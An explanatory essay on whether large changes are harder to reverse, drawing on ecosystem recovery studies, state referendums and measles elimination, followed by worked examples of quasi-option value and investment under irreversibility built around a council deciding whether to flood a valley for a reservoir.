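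The New Deal and Attlee's reforms suggest that large changes are less dangerous when their parts are fairly separate, because later decision-makers can remove some and keep others. The Supreme Court struck down Roosevelt's National Industrial Recovery Act in 1935, but the old-age pensions he introduced that year still exist. A later British government returned most of the steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service.

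### Reforms that need one another

Some reforms don't come apart so easily. On 3 September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. It could not sensibly have moved the lorries that month and the cars the next. Other reforms can begin separately but do harm until their counterparts arrive. Suppose a town is thinking of closing its central car park and running more buses, with these results:

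| | Car park open | Car park closed |
|---|---|---|
| Same buses | 0 | −20 |
| More buses | −10 | +30 |

Shoppers can't get to the centre if the town closes the car park first, and the buses run nearly empty if it adds them first. A council that tried either reform alone and judged it by the results would cancel it, and would never find out that the two together are worth 30.

This is a good reason to change both at once, but only because each depends on the other. If the council also reorganises its libraries in the same month, it gains nothing from the timing and makes the results harder to interpret. A council might be able to compare the four possible combinations of two reforms, for example by running pilots in different districts, but ten reforms have 1,024 possible combinations.

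Reforms that depend on one another can also be harder to reverse, because removing them one at a time can make things worse, just as introducing them one at a time can. Suppose the council closes the car park and adds the buses, and the result is −5 instead of +30. If it then withdraws the buses, the result falls to −20. If it restores them and reopens the car park instead, the result is −10. After each trial, the council seems better off keeping the whole package, but undoing both parts together would bring the town back to 0.

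## Testing the link between size and irreversibility

The argument for waiting depends on large changes being harder to undo than small ones. But people often call a change large because its effects have lasted. If lasting effects are part of what "large" means, then large changes are hard to undo by definition, and a council learns nothing about its valley from the claim.

A list of large changes drawn from memory tends to leave out those that were reversed, so most of the changes on it look permanent. In 1793, for example, the revolutionary government in France introduced a new calendar with ten-day weeks, and Napoleon brought the old one back at the start of 1806. The new calendar applied to everyone in France, but few people would name it if asked for the Revolution's large changes, probably because it didn't last.

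Scientific definitions can be circular in the same way. Buhr and colleagues cite an earlier review that identified four necessary conditions in researchers' definitions of a tipping point, one of which is irreversibility, or at least limited reversibility. Anyone who uses the term that way cannot then claim to have discovered that changes past a tipping point are hard to reverse.

To test the claim, researchers have to measure the size of a change without considering how long its effects last. They can use extent, intensity or the number affected, but these measures sometimes give different rankings. If a late frost slightly damages every orchard in a county and a bulldozer completely destroys one orchard, the frost does more damage by extent and the bulldozer does more by intensity.

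### Damaged ecosystems

Jones and Schmitz (2009), in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, came close to testing the effect of intensity directly. They gathered 240 studies of ecosystems recovering from logging, oil spills, trawling and other damage. For the few studies that had recorded conditions before the damage, they compared how far each measured quantity, such as the density of fish, had moved from its starting value with how long it took to return. Quantities that had moved further took longer, but the result was statistically significant only because of one extreme case, and the reported figures imply only about two dozen data points. Jones and Schmitz suggest that recovery time may depend on the kind of ecosystem instead. Forests took 42 years on average, while most other ecosystems took around ten.

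The comparison also covered only quantities that had fully recovered, which left out the cases that matter most to the argument for waiting. If severe damage often prevents recovery, the test could not have detected it. In 67 of the 240 studies, nothing the researchers measured had recovered. Some of those ecosystems may have needed more time, since just over half of the studies with unrecovered quantities had probably ended too soon to tell. Only 5 percent of all the studies reported conclusively that an ecosystem had changed permanently.

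In *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (2012), Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues also considered area. They compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 less disturbed ones. Water levels and flooding returned to normal almost at once, but plant and animal life recovered on average to only 77 percent of the reference level, even after a century. The storage and cycling of elements such as carbon and nitrogen reached 74 percent after 50 to 100 years. Few wetlands were that old, so the long-term figures are based on three sites for plants and animals and seven for the elements. Wetlands of more than 100 hectares appeared to recover sooner than smaller ones.

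The last result concerns the area that people restored, which may be very different from the area they had destroyed, so it does not necessarily contradict the claim that larger changes are harder to undo. A two-hectare marsh dug in the middle of 10,000 hectares of drained farmland is a small restoration after a large loss, and few plants or animals live near enough to colonise it. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues suggest that this kind of isolation may hinder the recovery of small wetlands.

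The comparison by area also covers only 25 wetlands, and the large ones tended to be different types from the small ones. Wetlands in inland hollows, which are usually small, had not fully recovered after 50 years, whereas those connected to rivers or tides recovered within about 30. It is therefore unclear from these data how much of the difference in recovery between large and small wetlands comes from area alone.

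Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later measured the harm that accumulates during recovery, which is part of the reversal loss. They called it the recovery debt in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (2017). Suppose a meadow has 20 percent of its normal number of insects when ploughing stops, and the number rises steadily to 80 percent over twenty years. The average shortfall is 50 percent, so the meadow has lost the equivalent of ten years of its normal insect population. Across 3,035 plots worldwide, the average yearly shortfall was between 46 and 51 percent for the number of organisms and between 27 and 33 percent for species diversity.

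Hurricanes left the smallest shortfalls in diversity, carbon and nitrogen, even though researchers had followed recovery for only two to seven years, when shortfalls should be near their worst. Former mines had the largest shortfalls in diversity and carbon. A hurricane can damage far more land than a mine, but it usually leaves soil, roots and seeds behind. The area damaged therefore seems a poor guide to irreversibility when the kinds of damage differ.

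The review is little help in comparing small and large damage of the same kind, because few of the original studies reported the area of the site. Nearly all the plots measured from under a square metre to a few hectares, regardless of how much of the surrounding land people had damaged.

A larger review, *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018), drew on 400 studies. Ecosystems recovered at a median rate of 2.9 percent a year, but recovery slowed with time and was rarely complete. Sites where people actively restored the ecosystem did no better overall than sites where they only stopped the damage, although just 16 studies compared the two approaches directly. Ecosystems came closest to full recovery after logging and remained furthest from it after nutrient pollution, even though felling a forest looks like the more drastic change. However,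 pollution from farms and towns is hard to stop completely, so it may still have been entering many lakes and rivers while researchers were measuring their recovery.

The argument for waiting requires the loss to grow faster than the benefit as changes get larger. A longer recovery after a larger change is not enough to show this, so the way recovery slows matters. Suppose one wood has lost 10 percent of its species and another has lost 90 percent. If each regains 3 percentage points a year, the first recovers in about 3 years and the second in 30. Added up over the whole recovery, the second wood's shortfall is 81 times as large, because it starts nine times as deep and lasts nine times as long.

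If each wood instead regains 3 percent of whatever is still missing each year, the badly damaged wood takes longer to get close to its old state, but its total loss is only nine times as large. The loss is then exactly proportional to the damage, and if the benefit is too, intensity doesn't support the premise. A recovery that starts quickly and then slows looks more like this pattern. Jones and colleagues could not tell which pattern recoveries follow, because they had measurements from only two points in each one.

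### Close referendums

Some of the best evidence on how long laws last comes from close votes. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, summarises his study of more than 800 policies that US states put to a referendum after 1900, all of which came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A policy that gets 50.5 percent is probably much like one that gets 49.5 percent, and something as trivial as rain on polling day might decide which passes. If the policies that narrowly passed still differ decades later from those that narrowly failed, the vote is the likely cause. Comparing policies that won and lost by landslides would reveal little about the effect of the vote, because they probably differ in many other ways.

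A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. So about one in five narrow passages had been reversed, compared with nearly two in five narrow rejections. This fits the idea that a society preserves more options by waiting than by acting, although some of the difference may come from states generally adopting more policies over time.

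Freitas-Groff also checked whether larger policies lasted longer. He rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on the state's finances. Neither predicted how much difference the vote still made decades later. Votes had less persistent effects when the policy directly affected more people or had attracted more news coverage beforehand. If size means the number of people affected, these results count against the claim that large changes last.

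He thinks this happens because most people stop paying attention to a policy after a referendum, so it stays as it is whether or not voters would still choose it. A licensing rule for barbers might last a century because hardly anyone remembers it, while a tax that everyone pays keeps coming up for debate. He found no evidence that policies build up their own support over time, so cases like the taxi drivers who defend the limit on licences may not generalise.

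However, these results concern persistence, not difficulty of reversal. A legislature might be able to repeal a forgotten law quickly if someone proposed it. Freitas-Groff also compared policies that passed with policies that failed. The difference could be smaller for policies affecting many people because the rejected ones pass later, often in a weaker form where there is room to bargain, rather than because the approved ones are easier to repeal. The study also covered only policies that people could put on a state ballot, so we can't infer from it how long the effects of a coup or a revolution would last.

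### Small acts that nobody can undo

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in south-eastern Australia. Their descendants spread across most of the continent, and neither fences nor introduced diseases have got rid of them. In 1844 fishermen on Eldey, an island off Iceland, killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, which were large flightless seabirds. Disclosing a secret can take even less effort. An official who lets slip an informant's name to one listener cannot take it back, just as a council cannot take back medical records it has published.

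A council can use size as a warning only if it can estimate size before acting, and releasing two dozen rabbits on one estate would not have looked like a large change. Someone could still defend the link between size and irreversibility by pointing out that the rabbits altered a continent, which does make the release large if size includes everything that eventually followed. But calling the release large because the rabbits kept spreading comes close to the original circular argument, since they kept spreading because nobody managed to stop them.

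The auks and the informant are stronger counterexamples. The fishermen killed two birds on one island, and the official changed what one listener knew. Neither act affected a large area or had to spread to become permanent. The killing was large only as a share of the remaining breeding birds, because those two were apparently the last. That share is a useful measure of size because a hunter or a council can sometimes estimate it in advance, and it doesn't depend on how long the effects last.

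### Large changes that came undone

By 2000, vaccination had ended the continuous spread of measles in the United States, a country of about 280 million people. On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status, along with those of Mexico and Bolivia. According to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026), a country loses this status when the same strain has circulated for at least 12 months, and the organization dated the start of the US outbreak to January 2025. By 12 November 2026, the US had confirmed 5,412 cases that year.

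A fairly small shift in behaviour preceded the outbreak. The share of US kindergarten children with the measles vaccine fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 percent in 2025–2026, so the share without it rose by more than half, from 4.8 to 7.6 percent. Vaccination rates in some places can be far below the national average.

The Independent's *Canada loses its measles-free status amid outbreak. How close is the US?* (2025) explains that a country has eliminated a disease when its only cases are small outbreaks linked to international travel, while eradication requires several years without a case anywhere in the world. Elimination has low persistence because travellers keep bringing the virus in and each year adds more children who are not immune until they are vaccinated.

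Countries can also regain measles elimination status. The Americas lost it in 2018, regained it in 2024 and lost it again in November 2025, when Canada lost its own. The organization's director called that loss reversible, according to The New York Sun's *America at Risk of Losing Measles Elimination Status* (2025). Canada declared its outbreak over in October 2026, but it must go 12 months without transmission before it can regain the status. Regaining the status does not reverse the deaths from measles, which The Korea Times' *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026) put at 13 in the US since 2025.

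The screwworm has followed a similar course. When Eckerström Liedholm gave his talk on wild animals, the fly had disappeared from southern North America and nearly all of Central America, but it survived in South America. Governments had driven it back over several decades by releasing vast numbers of sterile males. A female that mates with one lays eggs that don't hatch. Governments then had to keep releasing sterile flies in Panama to stop the species from moving north again, but it did so anyway. Mexico reported a case near its southern border in November 2024 and another less than 70 miles from the United States in September 2025.

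Both campaigns changed conditions across much of a continent and depended on continual work. Answering a question after his talk, Eckerström Liedholm said he thought there was a strong argument for choosing measures that need constant upkeep, at least at first, while people are still unsure of the effects. People can end such a measure, however large, by stopping the work. But the benefits can also disappear when hardly anyone wants them to, as happened with measles and the screwworm.

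A still larger campaign might have lasted better. Smallpox has not come back since the world eradicated it in the 1970s, because no infected people remain anywhere to restart its spread, and the only known stocks of the virus are in two laboratories. In this case, the campaign's greater reach did make the change harder to undo.

### When small decisions add up

Many of the decisions that allowed measles to return were easy to reverse. A parent who delays a child's vaccination can usually arrange it the following month. But when enough parents in one place delay, the virus can spread, and some children may die before the parents change their minds.

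The economist Alfred Kahn described this kind of problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, in New York State. Travellers mostly drove, flew or took the bus, and used the train when bad weather made the alternatives unreliable. Each choice was reversible, because someone who drove this week could take the train next week. Together, the choices left the railway with too little income, and the passenger service closed. Nobody had asked the travellers whether they valued having the train available.

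The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Nobody planned to destroy the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, but almost half of it disappeared between 1950 and 1970 as landowners converted one small tract after another.

Suppose a marsh consists of 100 plots, and each owner applies separately to the council for permission to drain theirs. As long as at least 30 plots stay wet, their plants and animals can recolonise any drained plot, and restoring it costs 1. With fewer than 30 wet plots, restoration fails everywhere, and each drained plot is a permanent loss of 10. If the council approves 70 applications and later regrets them all, the reversal loss is 70, but if it approves 71, the loss is 710.

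The same facts about the marsh can suggest that size and irreversibility are linked or that they are unrelated, depending on what counts as one action. If each plot is a separate action, size appears irrelevant, because the seventy-first plot is no larger than the others, yet draining it adds 640 to the loss. Size does appear to matter if the whole drainage programme is one action, since programmes of up to 70 plots are reversible and larger ones are not. Similarly, killing the last pair of great auks was a small act if counted separately, but it was also the end of centuries of hunting across the North Atlantic, which was a very large one.

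People with an interest in the outcome can exploit this. A developer can split one large scheme into 71 applications that each look harmless, and an opponent can describe a single house as the beginning of a new town. A reasonable way to avoid both tricks is to count everything a single decision settles as one action. When the council rules on one application, it should ask how much that plot would add to the loss, given how many plots are already dry. The twentieth plot adds 1, and the seventy-first adds 640. When the council sets a policy for all future applications, the policy is the action, so it should consider the whole marsh.

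In this example the best policy might be to approve up to 70 applications and refuse the rest. A council that considered only draining the whole marsh or none of it would miss this option. But in practice nobody would know that the threshold was exactly 30 wet plots, and a council that approved applications one at a time might find out only by crossing it, so it would be wiser to stop well short of 70.

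### The claim that survives

Among changes of the same kind in similar places, a larger one tends to be harder to undo if it destroys a larger share of what would repair the damage, brings the system closer to a threshold, or leaves fewer people able to reverse it. Size is a poor guide to reversibility across different kinds of change, as the two auks and the measles campaign show.

Even the narrower claim rests mostly on what people know about how particular systems recover, because none of the reviews compared small and large changes that were otherwise alike. If a council knows only that a proposed drainage scheme is far larger than any before it, it has some reason to be suspicious, since the marshes that reseeded earlier sites might not be able to reseed this one. Once the council learns which marshes would survive and how well they could reseed the land, it can learn little more from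 the scheme's size about whether the damage could be undone.

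## What it is worth to keep a choice open

A council that knows how hard its valley would be to restore still has to weigh that against ten years without a reservoir. Economists usually compare the two using the model that Arrow, Fisher and Henry developed, which Michael Hanemann later put into simpler notation. They work out the value of waiting from what the council would do with the knowledge it expects to gain.

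### The two-period model

The model has two periods, now and later. In the first, the council can flood the valley or leave it alone. If it leaves the valley alone, it faces the same choice in the second. *Option Value: Theory and Measurement* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) lists the assumptions. Flooding is permanent. The council knows what a reservoir would be worth in the first period but not in the second. Benefits rise in proportion to the area flooded, so the best choice is always to flood the whole valley or none of it. Any news about the second period arrives whether or not the council floods the valley. Fisher and Hanemann made this last assumption with wild plants in mind, because researchers discover a plant's medical uses by studying it, not by developing its habitat.

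A council that expects news can plan for each thing it might learn. It picks the better second-period choice for each possible finding, and then averages the results. A council that expects no news has to average first and then make one choice for every case. Let *B*(0) be the second-period benefit of leaving the valley alone, *B*(1) the benefit of having flooded it, and E the average over what might turn out to be true. From the second period, the two councils can expect

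with news: E[max(*B*(0), *B*(1))]

without news: max(E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]).

Keeping a choice open is worth at least as much to a council that will learn more before deciding as to one that won't, because the council can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done without it. The difference between the two values is the quasi-option value.

If the council floods the valley now, it will have no later choice that news could improve, so the prospect of news doesn't change the value of flooding now. That prospect can therefore turn a decision to flood into a decision to wait, but not the reverse. This is the irreversibility effect, the claim that the prospect of learning favours the choice that keeps more options open.

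*Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) draws the model as a decision tree and derives a rule for when to build. Suppose the valley may turn out to be worth more than the reservoir. The council should build now only if the reservoir's benefit in the first period is greater than the probability of that outcome multiplied by how much more the valley would be worth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) derives the same threshold and describes it as the expected loss in the cases where the council would reverse its decision if it could.

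### Numbers for the valley

Suppose a reservoir built now would gain the town 100 if the town grows, which has a probability of 0.6, and lose it 80 if the town doesn't grow. Leaving the valley alone for good counts as 0. The expected value of building now is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28.

If the council had to build now or never, it would build.

Suppose the council can instead wait ten years and find out whether the town is growing. If it is, the council builds and gains only 90, because the town has gone without the water meanwhile. If it isn't, the council leaves the valley alone and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, nearly twice as much as building now.

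Only part of the 54 comes from learning. A council that waited ten years and learned nothing would still expect the reservoir to do more good than harm, so it would build then, for an expected value of 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 80 = 22. The quasi-option value is the difference between the expected values of waiting with and without news, 54 − 22 = 32. This equals 0.4 × 80, the expected loss that Graham-Tomasi describes.

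The net advantage of waiting over building now is smaller, at 54 − 28 = 26. The difference of 6 is the expected delay cost, since the council has a 0.6 chance of losing 10 by building late.

Fisher and Krutilla interpret the quasi-option value as the subsidy that would correct the decision of a council that ignores the prospect of learning more later. Such a council compares 28 for building now with 22 for building later, and builds now. If the national government offered it 32 to leave the valley alone for the first ten years, it would compare 28 with 54 and wait. A tax of 32 on building now would have the same effect.

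The news doesn't have to be certain. Suppose the council will have only a forecast in ten years, which is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the town is going to grow. The council then builds if the forecast predicts growth. It does so correctly with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and mistakenly with a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so waiting is worth

0.48 × 90 − 0.08 × 80 = 36.8.

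That still beats building now. Waiting is the better choice only if the forecast is right at least about 70 percent of the time. If it is right less than about 63 percent of the time, it has no value, because a council that had waited would build regardless of the forecast. Graham-Tomasi proves more generally that a council expecting better information should flood less of the valley at first, or at least no more.

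Fisher and Hanemann calculated a quasi-option value for a real plant, using partly invented figures. In the 1970s, searchers in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico, found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. Breeders hoped to use it to produce corn that farmers would not have to replant annually. Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation of the land a 25 percent chance of producing any such benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and development a 90 percent chance of a future benefit, up to $7 billion. The average future benefit of development was $3.11 billion, about four times the $0.76 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so developers should have waited unless the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

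They also suggested asking the planner in charge how much she would pay for information about future benefits, assuming that she had kept the land as it was and could still act on what she learned.

### The firm's version

Dixit and Pindyck, in a parallel theory for firms, compared the chance to invest with a call option, which gives its owner the right but not the duty to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, so it should count the option's value as a cost of investing.

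Fisher sets out the basic version, in which a firm can build a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, which the firm can never recover, and has no running costs. A widget sells for 100 this year. From next year it will sell for either 150 or 50, with equal probability, and the price will never change again. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected revenue is worth 100 this year plus 1,000 for all later years, so building now makes an expected profit of 100.

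If the firm waits a year and the price rises, it can spend 1,000 to build a factory worth 1,650 and make 650. If the price falls, the factory would be worth only 550, so the firm doesn't build it. A one in two chance of making 650 a year from now is worth about 295 today. The usual rule is to invest whenever the expected profit is positive, but by following it here the firm would give up about 195, which is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

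Fisher's argument that the two theories are equivalent holds for the decisions they recommend but not for the option values they give. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, credits Mensink and Requate with pointing this out in 2005 and works out the exact relationship. Quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth with news than without it. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better the council can do if it may build now or later than if it must build now or never. Traeger calls the value of being able to build later without any news the simple option value.

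| Quantity | Comparison | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | Building now against never building | 28 − 0 = 28 |
| Simple option value | Waiting without news against never building | 22 − 0 = 22 |
| Quasi-option value | Waiting with news against waiting without it | 54 − 22 = 32 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | Best choice with waiting allowed against best choice now or never | 54 − 28 = 26 |

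Fisher's proof cancels the terms for building now, which is correct only if waiting would be better even without news. In the valley, a council that expected no news would build at once, because building now is worth 28 and waiting is worth 22. The two option values therefore differ by 6, the expected delay cost. With no delay cost, both would be 32.

Traeger's rule is to add the simple option value to the quasi-option value, and to build now only if the net present value is larger than that total. In the valley, the net present value is 28 and the option values total 54, so the council should wait. Analysts can easily go wrong by leaving out the simple option value. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its net present value is 1. If a delay reduces both the cost and the payment by a tenth, the quasi-option value is 0.45,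 and an analyst who compared only that with the net present value would go ahead. But the simple option value is 0.9, so waiting is worth 1.35 and the project should be delayed. If a delay instead reduced both by 40 percent, the quasi-option value would still be 0.3, but waiting would be worth only 0.9, less than the net present value, so the project should start at once.

Dixit and Pindyck's option value is easier to use because it is already net of what the council gives up by waiting. If it is positive, the council should wait. But it doesn't show how much of the advantage of waiting comes from learning, so Traeger prefers the other two quantities for explaining a decision.

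### If the council can change its mind

So far, a council that built by mistake has lost 80 and could do nothing about it. Suppose it can take the dam down. The reversal loss *L* then takes the place of the 80. Building now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × *L*,

and waiting is still worth 54.

| Reversal loss | Building now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 28 | 54 | Wait |
| 40 | 44 | 54 | Wait |
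| 15 | 54 | 54 | No difference |
| 5 | 58 | 54 | Build now |

The council should wait if the reversal loss, *L*, is more than 15. This follows from the earlier condition for waiting, *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, where *p* is the probability of a mistake and *D* is the delay cost. With *p* at 0.4 and *D* at 10, the condition becomes 0.4 × *L* > 6.

Being able to remove the dam may therefore make no difference to the decision. If removal cuts the loss from 80 to 40, the council still does better to wait. A permanent loss also doesn't always justify waiting. If the probability of a mistake were only 0.1, building now would be worth 82 and waiting 81, even if the full loss of 80 were permanent.

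Being able to reverse the decision also changes what the council gains from learning. In the original model, news was useless to a council that had already built. If the council can take the dam down at a reversal loss of 40, finding out about a mistake saves it 40, and the chance of doing so is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. A council that waited gains 32 from the same news, so the prospect of learning favours waiting by only 16. A subsidy of 32 for leaving the valley alone would now be too large.

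### How size enters

The waiting condition contains no term for size, so size matters only if it changes one of the quantities that do appear. Suppose the council is considering reservoirs of different sizes, where *s* is the size and the delay cost is 10*s*. The probability of a mistake is 0.4 for all of them. The council should then wait if

*L* > 15*s*.

Suppose first that the reversal loss is 10*s*. This is less than 15*s* for a reservoir of any size, so the council should build at once. If the loss were 20*s*, the council should wait before building even the smallest reservoir.

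Now suppose that the loss is 10*s*², so that doubling the size quadruples the loss.

| Size | Loss needed to justify waiting (15*s*) | Loss if it is 10*s* | Loss if it is 10*s*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | 30 | 90 |

With the squared loss, the council should build any reservoir smaller than 1.5 at once and wait before building a larger one. Greater size is therefore a reason to wait only if the reversal loss grows faster than the delay cost. Here, the delay cost grows in proportion to the benefit. The reversal loss can grow faster than that if the change crosses a threshold or destroys whatever would have repaired the damage.

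Larger size can also be a reason to go ahead. Suppose that reversing any of the reservoirs costs a fixed 12 for a public inquiry and a demolition crew, plus 3 for each unit of size. The loss is then 12 + 3*s*, which is more than 15*s* only if *s* is less than 1. The council should wait before building a small reservoir but build a large one immediately, because the fixed cost is smaller relative to the large one's benefits.

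These results assume that large reservoirs are no more likely to be mistakes than small ones. If the probability of a mistake were 0.4 for small reservoirs and 0.6 for large ones, the council should delay any large one whose reversal loss was more than about 6.7*s*. A loss of 10*s* would then justify waiting, although it didn't before.

### Choosing how much to do now

The council may not have to choose between the whole reservoir and nothing. Suppose it can flood part of the valley now and the rest after the news arrives, and that the benefit of each part doesn't depend on the others. The reversal loss is 10*s*², where *s* is now only the part flooded first. Flooding that part now instead of later gains 10*s* if the town grows and loses 10*s*² if it doesn't, so the expected gain over waiting is

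0.6 × 10*s* − 0.4 × 10*s*² = 6*s* − 4*s*².

The gain from building now instead of waiting is greatest at *s* = 0.75, where it is 2.25. If the whole scheme has a size of 1, building all of it now beats waiting by 2, so building three-quarters of it now is slightly better. If the whole scheme has a size of 3, building all of it now is worse than waiting by 18, but the council can still gain 2.25 by building 0.75 now and leaving the rest. In this example, then, the council should start with a small part of a large reservoir rather than build it all at once or wait.

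*Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* considers a planner who can choose when to build but not how much. If the scheme is larger than the best size, the planner should wait until environmental costs are lower than they would need to be for a scheme of the best size. A planner who could make the scheme smaller would not have to wait as long.

However, the irreversibility effect does not always hold when the council can choose the scale of development. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions of the all-or-nothing model change when development can take any level. The most important change, reported by Fisher and Krutilla, is that a council that expects to learn may do best to develop more at first than one that does not.

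For example, suppose the town is as likely to grow as not, and the council can build a small reservoir or a large one. It can enlarge a small reservoir later but can't shrink or remove a reservoir of either size. The second-period benefits are as follows.

| | Town grows | Town doesn't grow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley left alone | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Small reservoir | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Large reservoir | 20 | 0 | 10 |

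A reservoir of either size also brings a benefit of 1 in the first period. If the council expects no news, it should leave the valley alone, which is worth 12, rather than build, which is worth 11. If it expects to find out whether the town will grow, it will want a reservoir in either case and is unsure only of the size. Waiting is then worth 20, but building the small reservoir now is worth 21, because the council gets the first-period benefit and can still enlarge the reservoir if the town grows. The prospect of learning therefore leads the council to flood part of a valley it would otherwise have left alone.

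If the council could build only the large reservoir, it would wait whether or not it expected news, as the original model implies. The intermediate option changes this result because it gives up a choice the council won't need (keeping the valley) and preserves one it will (how large to build).

Economists have found conditions under which the original result survives. Mäler shows that a council expecting better information floods no more land at first than one that doesn't, provided that the benefits in each period depend only on how much of the valley is under water in that period and that each further hectare adds less than the one before. The example breaks the second condition, because in a growing town the small reservoir is worse than none while the large one is better than either. Graham-Tomasi reaches a similar result by a different proof. Fisher and Krutilla divide the land into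 separate areas and apply the all-or-nothing model to each. They think such a division is plausible for a large or varied tract, but are less confident that the benefits of developing one area don't depend on what happens in the next.

### Small costs of reversal

An investment that a firm can undo at no cost is at the other extreme from a permanent dam. Suppose a machine costs 1,000, never wears out and can always be sold for 1,000, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Keeping the machine for a year costs the firm 50 in interest, so it should buy the machine if it will earn more than 50 this year and sell it when it no longer does. The firm doesn't need to forecast earnings beyond this year. In *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, Davis and Cairns (2015) derive a similar rule for completely reversible projects: invest when the project's cash flow covers the cost of tying up the money.

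Between these extremes, a cost of reversal creates a range in which it is best to do nothing. Mäler finds such a range when he adds a fixed cost for restoring each hectare. Suppose the ten years have passed, and the next hectare flooded would be worth 12 minus 1 for every hundred hectares already under water. Restoring a hectare costs 3. If the council has flooded less than 1,200 hectares, it should flood up to 1,200. If it has flooded more than 1,500, it should restore land until it is down to 1,500. In between, it should leave things as they are. A council with 1,400 hectares under water has flooded too much, but restoring land would cost more than it was worth.

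Mäler also finds no general irreversibility effect in this case. Better information may lead the council to flood either more or less at first, partly because the information now helps a council that has flooded too much as well as one that has waited.

Abel and Eberly (1996), in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, studied a firm that buys equipment at one price and can sell it only at a lower one. They calculated two user costs of capital, one for buying and one for selling. A user cost is roughly what it costs to have a machine for a given time, including interest and any loss in its value. The firm should buy when another machine would bring in more revenue than the higher user cost, sell when its last machine brings in less than the lower one, and otherwise do nothing.

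If the purchase and resale prices of equipment are equal, the two user costs are the same and the firm adjusts to every change in demand. Abel and Eberly found that even a small gap between the prices opens a sizable range of inaction, because the user costs are then closer to those of a firm that can never resell its equipment than to those of a firm that can resell it at no loss.

A rough calculation suggests why small costs have such large effects. Suppose demand fluctuates at random, and the firm lets its stock of machines drift within a band of width *w* around the ideal before it buys or sells. A wide band loses revenue, and the loss grows roughly with *w*². A narrow band means more buying and selling, because demand keeps pushing the firm to the edges, and the cost of this is roughly *c*/*w*, where *c* is what the firm loses by buying a machine and selling it again. In suitable units,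 the total is

*w*² + *c*/*w*,

which is smallest when *w* is the cube root of *c*/2. Cutting *c* to a thousandth of its value therefore narrows the band only to a tenth. As long as selling a machine costs anything at all, the firm will put up with a noticeable mismatch before it acts.

A small cost of reversal can justify delaying the firm's last machine, but it isn't enough to justify delaying a valuable reservoir. The last machine would earn barely more than it costs, so putting off the purchase loses almost nothing. *D* is therefore close to zero in the waiting condition, and a small reversal loss *L* makes waiting the better choice. In the valley *D* is 10, so the council should go ahead unless *L* is more than 15. A low cost of reversal is a good reason to put off changes that are only just worth making, whether they are large or small.

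A firm that is more cautious about buying equipment doesn't necessarily end up with less of it. In *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999), Abel and Eberly describe two opposing effects of being unable to resell equipment. The higher user cost discourages the firm from buying, but when demand falls, the firm is left with equipment it would have sold. They call the second the hangover effect, and either can be larger. Similarly, councils that can't remove dams may be more reluctant to build them than councils that can, yet still have more dams a century later.

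## When waiting is the wrong response

In the valley example, building the reservoir at once was worth 28 and waiting ten years was worth 54. This assumed that the council was certain to learn whether the town would grow, that it would lose only 10 by building late, that the site would still be there, and that later councils would choose well. If one of these assumptions is wrong enough, the council should build now, even if nobody can ever remove the dam.

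### No news, or an expensive delay

Suppose the ten years reveal whether the town will grow only with probability *q*. If they do, waiting is worth 54. If they don't, the council builds anyway, and waiting is worth 22. Overall, waiting is worth

54*q* + 22(1 − *q*) = 22 + 32*q*,

which is more than 28 only if *q* is above about 0.19. The council doesn't need to be confident of learning anything, then. One chance in five of a definite answer is enough, because a mistake would cost 80 and the delay costs only 10.

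The new information must also be able to change the decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) shows that the prospect of better information favours flexibility only if some possible findings would lead to more development and others would leave people wishing they had done less. If the reservoir brought the town a gain of 100 with growth and 10 without it, the council would not regret building, whatever a census showed.

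MichaelA points out that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to decide with better information later, or if they expect the action itself to become more valuable. He thinks actions sometimes gain value with time but more often lose it. In the valley, a council that expected no new information should wait only if a reservoir built in ten years would be worth more than 100 to a growing town.

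Now suppose the council is sure to learn the truth, but delay costs more than 10. If the delay cost is *D*, waiting is worth 0.6 × (100 − *D*), which falls below the 28 from building now once *D* exceeds about 53. Even if building late lost half the reservoir's benefit, the council would still do better to wait.

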